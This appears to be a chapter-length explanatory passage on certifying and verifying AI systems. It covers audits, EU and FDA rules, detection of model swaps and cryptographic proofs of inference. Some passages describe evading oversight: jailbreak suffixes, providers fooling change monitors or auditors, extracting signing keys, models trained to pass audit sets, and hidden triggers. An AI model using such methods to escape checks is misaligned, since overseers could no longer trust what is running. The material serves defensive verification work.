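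*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing certificates on independently verified outcomes instead of internal processes. It compares an AI system to a car, whose buyers rely on performance tests and not only on how the factory works. Like the outcome-based measures discussed earlier, this approach suits harms common enough to count. But for the poison-gas rule, evidence about the company's procedures is among the best available.

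### A proof with a radius

A third kind of certificate is a mathematical proof that a model has a certain property. The proof does not depend on an assessor's opinion, and anyone with the model can repeat the calculation. *Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, provides such proofs for image classifiers. It protects them against small changes to a picture, such as faint specks that an attacker adds to make a model misread a road sign.

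To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the model classify them all. It then returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Nobody can then alter the system's answer by changing the original picture by less than

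R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p, which is 1.28 for p = 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is

R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

The radius is a distance, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root.

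The proof assumes the worst model that could have produced the measured p. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the noisy copies scatter around a slightly different point, but the new cloud of copies overlaps with the old one. In the worst case, all of the model's errors lie in the direction of the move, and the winning answer's probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the top answer's probability from 0.9 to no less than 0.75. A move of 0.64 could lower it to 0.5, and beyond that another answer could become more likely.

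The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the rule of three applies again. If 3,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p is at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55. The estimate is unusually trustworthy because the system generates the noise itself from a known distribution. An auditor who writes test questions for a chatbot does not know the distribution of questions users will ask.

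### Why the guarantee is narrow

The guarantee holds only for the weights that produced it. Retraining can change p for any picture, so someone has to measure it again. The guarantee also covers only the pictures that someone has measured, because each has its own p and radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer against all changes smaller than 0.5 for 49 per cent of the pictures. If the system gets a picture wrong, the same mathematics can only prove that the answer stays wrong under small changes.

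How change is measured matters just as much. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Making it brighter by 1 per cent of the full range, which a person would barely notice, moves it by 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9. That is about six times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Turning the picture slightly may well move it further, so a proof with that radius doesn't guarantee the result when the camera is slightly tilted.

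A company can also lose the guarantee by trying to save computing time. The proof applies to the system that combines many noisy copies, which takes more computation per answer than the bare model. If the company certifies that system but deploys the bare model, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover the model in use.

Text needs a different method, because one cannot add a little noise to a word. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed *erase-and-check*, which defends a chatbot against strings of characters that attackers attach to forbidden requests. In its simplest form, a safety filter checks the request and a series of shortened versions, each with one more word or word fragment erased from the end. The system blocks the request if the filter objects to any of them. If the attacker has added no more fragments than the system erases, one of the shortened versions is the original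 request, so a filter that would catch the original will also catch the extended version. The guarantee does not apply if the filter would have missed the original, or if the attacker rewords the request instead of extending it.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, discuss the same problem in vehicles and robots. They argue that even a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when connected to the requirements of the whole system. They propose writing down the assumptions under which each component should work, such as the quality of the sensors, and the requirements its output should meet. These assumptions are in effect validity conditions, and software can check some of them while the system is running.

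### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a *high-risk* AI system goes on the market. The assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and security. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including biometrics, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys, and AI systems that affect the safety of those products can also count as high-risk.

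These duties do not apply yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them less than a week before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

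The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers to assess their own systems, without any outside body, for every use in Annex III except biometrics. This procedure is called *internal control*. A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied *harmonised standards* (the official European technical standards) or common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

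Whether an outsider examines a biometric system at all therefore depends on the standards, which are late. Nannini, Smith and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) that the European standards organisations were aiming to finish them in the last quarter of 2026. For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure that the product law already requires, and the assessment must now also cover the AI requirements and the company's quality management.

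An employer who uses an AI tool to choose job applicants will therefore usually rely on the provider's own declaration. The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows the system best and there may not be enough qualified assessors. The Act allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for more uses later, but the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

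Sometimes the employer must do the assessment. A business that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk recruitment tool legally becomes the provider of that tool. Under the amended Act, the original company must then hand over documentation, describe known weaknesses and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So a sentence in the terms of use could leave an employer to certify a model it knows very little about.

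When a provider needs a notified body, it can normally choose which one, so the assessor has the same reason to please its client as an auditor under the Digital Services Act does. The Omnibus changes this for some of the most widely used systems, such as those of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment of these systems, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, but the Commission can take the work away at once if the body does it badly.

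The European Commission's *Article 44* allows a notified body's certificate to last up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for one under Annex I. If a provider updates its system every month, and each update has a one in ten chance of breaking a requirement, the chance that none of the 48 updates in four years breaks one is 0.9^48, or 0.6 per cent. The notified body must act if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, but that depends on someone noticing, so most of the protection has to come from the rule about changes.

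### Substantial modification

A system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

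The recital, which explains the law but is not itself binding, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition refers to changes that do affect it. This matters when a provider swaps in a new model. The provider cannot know whether the new model complies without testing it, so under the definition's narrower wording it would have to do much of a new assessment privately to find out whether the law requires one. The recital's wording is more cautious and easier to apply, but it would make providers repeat the procedure for many harmless updates.

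A series of small updates can also make a certificate untrue. Suppose a recruitment tool passed its assessment with a gap of 2 percentage points between the invitation rates for men and women, and the provider treats any shift of less than half a point as insignificant. If each monthly update adds 0.4 points, no single update counts as significant, but after a year the gap is 6.8 points. The provider would catch this by comparing each new version with the assessed version instead of the previous one.

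Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exemption, a credit-scoring system that adjusts itself every week as new repayment records come in could need 52 assessments a year.

A typical chatbot does not clearly qualify for the exemption, because its weights stay fixed until the provider replaces them. But the provider might not need the exemption, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. How much this excludes depends largely on how specific the plan has to be. An assessor can evaluate a plan to retrain on a described kind of data within stated error limits, but a plan to "improve the model regularly" would cover almost any change.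 Under internal control, the provider both writes the plan and decides whether it is good enough. An authority might discover that a plan was too broad only when it asked for the documentation, perhaps after something had gone wrong.

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with outside tools, can start behaving differently without a new version, for example because they have stored new memories. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Regulators have yet to endorse this legal argument, and the AI Office had published no guidance on agents as of early 2026. But it is hard to see how a provider could show that it had planned a change it cannot trace.

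A significant design change also brings older systems under the Act's full requirements. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can keep selling that type of system without an assessment as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale uncertified for years, and its provider would have a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

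### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed system for planned changes. Normally a manufacturer needs the agency's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes under a *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

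A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA's decision then covers a range of versions instead of one.

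The European exemption and the American plans rest on the same idea, but the FDA examines the plan before anyone relies on it. For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, no outsider examines the planned changes. The European process for medical devices that need a notified body is closer to the American one, because that body can examine the planned changes as part of its assessment.

Repeated attempts remain a statistical problem even with outside review. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow a retrained version if it recognises at least 180 of 200 strokes in a test. A version that recognises only 87 per cent of strokes in the long run, short of the intended 90, would still pass about 12 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer trained ten such versions and tested each on new scans, the chance that at least one passed would be about 73 per cent.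 The protocol can guard against this, as a leaderboard can, by limiting the number of attempts or requiring the chosen version to be retested on new scans.

### The 9 per cent figure

Permission to change a device also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check how the changed device works on patients. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2024 paper by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. They read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that only 9.0 per cent, or about 62, contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, which follows a device's performance after its release.

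This finding is about documents, and a manufacturer may monitor a device without saying so in the summary. Manufacturers must in any case report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The description of the figure changes slightly when others cite it. Pavel Dolin and colleagues, for example, describe it in a 2025 position paper as the share of AI healthcare tools that "include a post-deployment surveillance plan", which readers could easily take as a statement about what manufacturers do.

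The figure is also becoming dated, because the review leaves out at least 300 of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA had authorised by January 2025, and all those authorised since the agency issued its guidance on change plans. The review is still good evidence that a doctor who reads the public summary of an older device will seldom learn whether anyone planned to study it after release.

### When the assessor is the weak point

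The American start-up Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates and reports. An accuser alleges that certificates were issued without anyone doing the assessment work. The most common of these documents in the United States is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A "Type II" report covers how those controls worked over a period of time. These reports cover data protection, not the behaviour of AI models, but many AI companies show them to customers.

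In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused the compliance platform Delve of selling fake compliance (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The customer alleged that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the conclusions that auditors then signed. The customer also alleged that more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients over six months had gone through the same two audit firms.

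The security advisory firm IANS describes the main evidence in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). An analysis of leaked reports found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, down to a word missing from one sentence.

Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditors. It also said that the accuser had described standard templates as pre-filled evidence.

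The identical wording is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems, because audit reports follow prescribed forms and a shared template would repeat a missing word even if the audits were honest. Identical results would be harder to explain. If 5 per cent of honest audits ended in a qualified opinion, the chance of 259 in a row without one would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. The most serious allegation is that some conclusions were written before the observation period ended. Even if the wording came from a template, an auditor could not know in advance that a control would work until the end of June.

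In April, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, which had accepted Delve into its start-up programme, had quietly dropped the company. The investor's decision does not establish that the fraud allegations are true.

Even if Delve is right, the case shows that a single report can look plausible to a customer, and that only someone with hundreds of reports can notice that they are alike. Accreditation bodies and regulators could routinely collect and compare them. A low price can sometimes warn a buyer. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for a package that was supposed to include a SOC 2 report, a second security certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. That works out to $30 per hour of testing, even if everything else was free.

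DeepDelver also admits that the company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. A company that only wants the document gains nothing when its assessor finds a fault, and neither does an audit firm that fears losing next year's contract. The hospital that later relies on the document would benefit greatly from the fault being found, but it has no part in the transaction.

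IANS advises companies to confirm that their auditor designed its own tests, and to pick five to ten controls at random and check that the evidence exists. These spot checks take little effort and protect against wholesale fabrication, but not against an assessor who occasionally cuts corners. If half of the evidence were invented, five checks would miss it only 3 per cent of the time, but if a tenth were invented, even ten checks would miss it 35 per cent of the time.

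### The case for certificates

A certificate is useful even though many things can make it misleading, because it provides a baseline. If the hospital's patients start receiving bad advice in June, the hospital can compare the assistant with what the assessor examined on 1 March. Without that record, the company could reply that the assistant had always worked this way, and nobody could prove otherwise. A certificate that identifies the exact model also makes a later substitution detectable, if someone can check which model is running.

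A certificate also identifies who is responsible for each claim. The company has stated in writing what the product is for, and the assessor has stated that it meets the standard. If either statement is false, the hospital has somebody to hold to account, and an assessor with a reputation or an accreditation to lose has a reason to be careful. The Delve dispute suggests that this accountability can be limited. Delve said the auditors were responsible for the opinions, and IANS cautions that the liability may end up with the companies that relied on the reports.

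The third benefit, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues emphasise, is that certificates can make safety profitable. Buyers can currently hardly tell a careful AI company from one that uses the same marketing language. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73 per cent of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing a product's weaknesses does not solve the problem, because it also informs competitors and potential plaintiffs, which puts the company at a disadvantage to those that keep quiet.

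George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" describes what happens when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose half of all AI assistants for patients are safe and half are unsafe. A safe one is worth $100 to a hospital and costs $80 to build, while an unsafe one is worth $40 and costs $30. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value of $70. Nobody can build a safe assistant for that, so only the unsafe ones remain on sale. A reliable certificate that costs $10 would keep safe assistants on the market, because their makers would spend $90 on each and could charge up to $100.

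This can work even if the certificate is imperfect. If a share s of the certified assistants is unsafe, a certified assistant is worth 100 − 60s dollars on average. The makers of safe assistants can cover their costs if this average is at least $90, so at most one certified assistant in six can be unsafe. If assessors certify a larger share of unsafe assistants, the safe ones disappear from the market again, even though every assistant still on sale may have a valid certificate.

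## Checking that the approved model is the one running

The hospital's certificate covers version 3.2 of the patient assistant, but the hospital reaches the assistant over the internet and receives only text. If the company switched to a cheaper model overnight, the answers might look much the same.

The models behind AI services do change, sometimes without the provider noticing. In 2025 Anthropic took weeks to discover faults that degraded Claude's answers, even though they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one fault kept the model from choosing the most likely words, and that Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. It also describes tests of companies that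 host Kimi K2, a model with public weights, in which some services scored only 61 to 72 per cent for similarity to a reference version.

The hospital can look for changes in the model without the company's help. A proof that version 3.2 produced a given answer would be stronger evidence, but only the company can supply it.

### Comparing two samples of text

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one unfamiliar answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. The hospital needs a reference sample of answers from the approved model and a sample from today's service, so that it can test statistically whether both came from the same model. If the weights are public, the hospital can generate the reference sample itself. Otherwise, it can use answers collected from the service on 1 March, provided that version 3.2 was running that day.

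Such a test has a *false alarm rate*, the chance of reporting a change when there was none, and a *power*, the chance of reporting a change that did happen. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is tolerable for a single audit, but a hospital that tested every hour at that rate would get about 438 false alarms a year.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave models 25 fragments of Wikipedia and let them continue each one for 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They compared continuations of the same fragment position by position and counted the matching tokens. The distance between the two samples is then

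average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between them

Suppose two answers from the reference match in 12 places on average, two from the service also match in 12, and an answer from the reference matches one from the service in 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, calculate the distance again, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the auditor reports a change.

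With ten answers per fragment, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. It always detected when the reference was replaced by a model from a different family, but it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

A provider might also divert only part of its traffic to another model. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, mixed texts from two OpenAI models and used GPT-2, an older model, to compare how predictable the texts were. With 22,000 texts in each sample, their test detected a rise in the second model's share from 1 to 5 per cent, but not from 0 to 1 per cent. Such a test should therefore easily detect a fault affecting 16 per cent of requests, but would probably miss a provider diverting 1 per cent. The experiment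 used old models in a laboratory, so the exact limits will differ for a current service.

### Reading the odds of a single token

Before a model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every possible token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These *log probabilities* contain much more information than the text alone.

Suppose an update lowers the probability of a token from 0.500 to 0.495. An auditor who only counts how often the token appears would need about 157,000 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. The token's log probability falls from −0.693 to −0.703, and an auditor who could see that figure could detect the change from a single reply if the service always returned exactly the same figure for the same model.

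In practice, log probabilities vary from one request to the next, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, average them over several requests. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare each possible token's average log probability between an earlier and a later set of requests. As before, shuffling the results between the two sets shows how often noise alone would produce a difference at least that large.

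### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Most services do not return log probabilities. The 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues works without them by searching for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. The model then picks the most probable token, and on most prompts it gives the same reply every time, even after a small update. On a border input, the most probable tokens are tied, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them, so the reply varies. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, so one of the replies stops appearing. To find border inputs, they submit many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply.

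If an auditor sends three requests using one border input, where two replies are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same reply each time with probability 2 × (1/2)³, causing a false alarm in 25 per cent of tests. Ten requests would reduce this to 0.2 per cent. Using several prompts works better for the same money, and the researchers settled on five prompts with three requests each. If the auditor raised the alarm only when each of the five prompts gave the same reply all three times, chance alone would trigger it about once in 1,000 tests.

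The table compares the three methods. The yearly costs are for hourly tests at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| | Generated text (Gao and colleagues) | Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text, and a reference | Log probabilities, which 23% of the services reached returned | Text, and earlier answers |
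| Smallest fine-tuning detected | 42 steps, more than half the time | 1 step | 1 step |
| False alarms | 5% per test | Set by the auditor; unknown on live services | 25% for one prompt and three requests, far lower with more; unknown on live services |
| Cost | Under $1 per audit, $146 a year | $0.14 a year | $2.20 a year |
| Live services | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights | 37 suspected changes on 189 services in over four months | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days |

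*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, and one step on one example is about the smallest update a provider could make. The border-input method scored 0.87 at detecting these one-step updates, meaning an altered model received a higher change score than an unaltered one in 87 per cent of comparisons. Log probabilities were less reliable at detecting LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

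### What the tests found on live services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, one or two of the 31 would have been flagged by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. Some services differed from Meta's weights more than an entirely different model would have.

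The 37 suspected changes in the log probabilities are harder to judge, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers used a strict threshold, counting a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service. When they asked four of the providers, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, whose users might reasonably think they know what they are getting. The researchers found no changes on the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

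One of the eight changes found with border inputs has a public explanation. On 29 January, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The company announced this in its changelog, but a customer who did not read it would have kept requesting the smaller model and receiving the larger one.

### Harmless variation

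Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. The order in which a service adds its numbers depends on the chips, the software and how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and received 80 different answers.

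An auditor therefore has to decide which variation to accept, and can measure it by running the approved model on several acceptable kinds of hardware. Accepting more kinds makes the test miss more small changes. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two types of Nvidia chip, a slight increase in one model's sampling temperature became hard to distinguish from the difference between the chips.

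A real change may also be harmless, such as a move to new chips or the correction of a fault that gave patients bad advice. In one of the 37 cases, the displayed tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text. The methods cannot tell these causes apart. Whether an update legally counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect, which the methods also do not measure. After an alarm, the hospital should repeat its safety tests. If there is no alarm, the assistant probably still has any faults it had on 1 March.

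Unlike safety tests, change detection may pick up signs of a secret trigger like the 64-bit one discussed earlier, because installing one by fine-tuning would usually also shift the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues could detect that a model had received extra training on computer code by looking only at its continuations of Wikipedia text. A regulator could therefore learn that somebody had altered the model without knowing what the alteration does. This would not work if the trigger was already in the model when the regulator collected the reference answers, or if the company put it in separate software.

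A strategic provider could recognise a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour and keep serving that customer the old model. Providers can also make monitoring more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum output of 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through the gateway OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

If the auditor has the weights, agreeing on a *seed* with the company makes the test much stricter. The seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices, so an auditor who reruns the model with the same seed should get nearly the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and that 300 tokens were enough to detect heavy quantisation almost without error. If the weights are secret, the auditor needs a way to check the calculation without repeating it.

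### Committing to a model

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short code that ties the company to one exact set of weights. It is usually built with a Merkle tree. The company divides the weights into blocks and computes a *hash* of each, a short code that changes completely if anything in the block changes. It then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single code, the *root*, is left. Finding different weights with the same root is practically impossible.

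The assessor can print the root on the certificate next to "version 3.2". To show later that one block belongs to the approved model, the company reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the root and compare it with the printed one. If the model has a billion blocks, the company needs to reveal only 30 hashes to prove that one block belongs to it.

A commitment does not reveal which model produced an answer. The company could publish the root for version 3.2 and run version 3.3.

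### Proving where an answer came from

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the company proves that the committed weights, given this question and this seed, produce exactly this text. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying and adding, so the auditor mainly has to check enormous sums. The *sumcheck protocol* does this without adding up the terms. Suppose the company claims that the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y produces these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then goes as follows:

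1. The company adds up over y and sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 3 + 4x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 23.
3. The company sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 11 + y. The auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
4. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 7, and checks that h(7) = 18 agrees with f(5, 7), a value the company has to derive from the numbers it committed to.

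If the company claimed a total of 11, it would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line gives a wrong value at x = 5 unless they meet there. The company then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and it will almost certainly fail by the last round. Real systems choose x from so many values that picking the point where the lines meet is practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

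This protocol does not suit some operations in a language model. For those, the company proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table agreed beforehand, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving one pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents. An auditor can check it in 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core.

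At that price, proving every answer from the chatbot with a billion requests a day would cost $64 million a day. But the company could commit to all of the day's answers, and the regulator could then choose 300 at random for proof, at a total cost of about $19. If another model had written 1 per cent of the answers, the regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that the company couldn't prove. The company has to commit before the regulator chooses, or it could use the approved model for just those 300 questions.

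Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. For secret weights, he points to Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides them. FlashProve has handled a Llama 4 model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. It takes an average of about nine seconds per text when working on 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at once. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the text. FlashProve does not check random choices between tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

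Neither system requires the auditor to trust the company or a chip maker. The auditor still has to trust the hash function and the checking software, and to know that the root belongs to the model the assessor examined.

Rounding errors complicate that last condition, because they make the ordinary version of a model unsuitable for an exact proof. Sable therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the conversion may do little harm to ability. But a safety audit of the original does not automatically cover the converted model, so the assessor should test the converted model and the company should serve that one to patients.

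Proofs that take less computation check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation and then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas proving a run of the 7-billion-parameter model used for comparison took 388 seconds with zkLLM. Checking a single path can miss a deviation elsewhere, and the company has to reveal the weights along that path. These limits may be acceptable for routine spot checks, with a full proof when something looks wrong.

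### Proving an audit result

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the same techniques to let a company prove how well a committed model does on texts that an auditor has chosen. For one text of 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds with a model of 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds with one of 13 billion, counting only the operations the prototype covers. Committing to the weights took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, but a company has to do this only once. At 130.6 seconds per text, an audit of the larger model with 10,000 texts would take one processor about 15 days.

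A proof can also cover cases that arrive after release. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* presents OATH, a system that certifies a model's fairness on the data the provider receives during deployment. OATH uses a "cut-and-choose" approach, in which, broadly, the provider fixes its answers first and then proves a random selection of them. The hospital could not use OATH for medical advice, because such advice has no agreed yes-or-no answer to count.

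### Attestation by secure hardware

*Attestation* replaces most of the mathematics with a special processor. The maker builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the program it loads, and the program hashes the model's weights. The chip then signs these hashes together with a fresh random number from the hospital, so the company cannot reuse an old signature. The hospital checks the signature with the maker's public key and compares the hashes with the certificate.

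Running a model in a processor's protected mode is far faster than producing a cryptographic proof, because the model runs normally. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024 with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and found that the protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7 per cent.

Secure hardware can also host an audit. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside a protected area. The auditor does not see the weights, and the company does not see the questions. The signed result identifies the model by its hash, so a customer can later check that the public service runs the same model.

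The hospital now has to trust the chip maker and the design of the protected area, as Xia and colleagues note. It also has to trust that the company hasn't tampered with its own machines. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts a server's signing keys using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. A provider with such a key could sign a statement that it is running the approved model when it isn't. Attestation therefore protects well against accidental substitutions and dishonest employees without access to the machines, but less well against a provider determined to cheat.

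### The right cases and all of the traffic

A company can prove that it ran the approved model even if that model is bad. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered a model's training data so that the model did well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. A zero-knowledge proof correctly certified that the model was over 99 per cent accurate on the audit set, but the model was right less than 30 per cent of the time on new cases of the same kind.

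Many such schemes are open to this attack because they certify behaviour only on a fixed set of cases. An auditor can make the attack much harder by having the company commit to the weights first and then drawing new cases at random, so the company cannot train the model on them. This doesn't help with uses that the auditor's cases leave out, such as questions about doses for children.

Proofs also cover only the answers that go through the proving system. The company could give the regulator proven answers from version 3.2 and send everyone else to version 3.3. The hospital can protect itself by having its software reject any answer without a valid proof or attestation that covers the filter and the standing instructions as well as the model. A regulator cannot protect the whole public this way, because most people will never check a proof.

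*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes attaching devices to a data centre's network to record evidence of the work its computers do. This evidence contains business secrets and customers' data, so the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. The devices could reveal work that the company left out of its own account, but not work done on undeclared servers elsewhere.

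### Can verifiability undermine accountability?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than individual loopholes. To make a claim about an AI system verifiable, researchers must translate a complicated governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues contend that existing approaches share unexamined assumptions about this translation and commit systematic fallacies. Dishonest companies can exploit the resulting gaps, leaving the public to trust an untrustworthy process. They want the field to work with other disciplines to develop both technical and non-technical ways of verifying claims.

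The audit that certified 99 per cent accuracy proved only that the model was accurate on one list of cases. People wanted to know whether the model was accurate in general, and the word "certified" would have led them to miss the difference. The company might even be better off with the proof, since people would at least have questioned an unsupported claim of 99 per cent. A proof of fairness has a similar problem. In the dispute over COMPAS, each side could have proved its own figures with perfect cryptography, and they would still have disagreed about which figure mattered.

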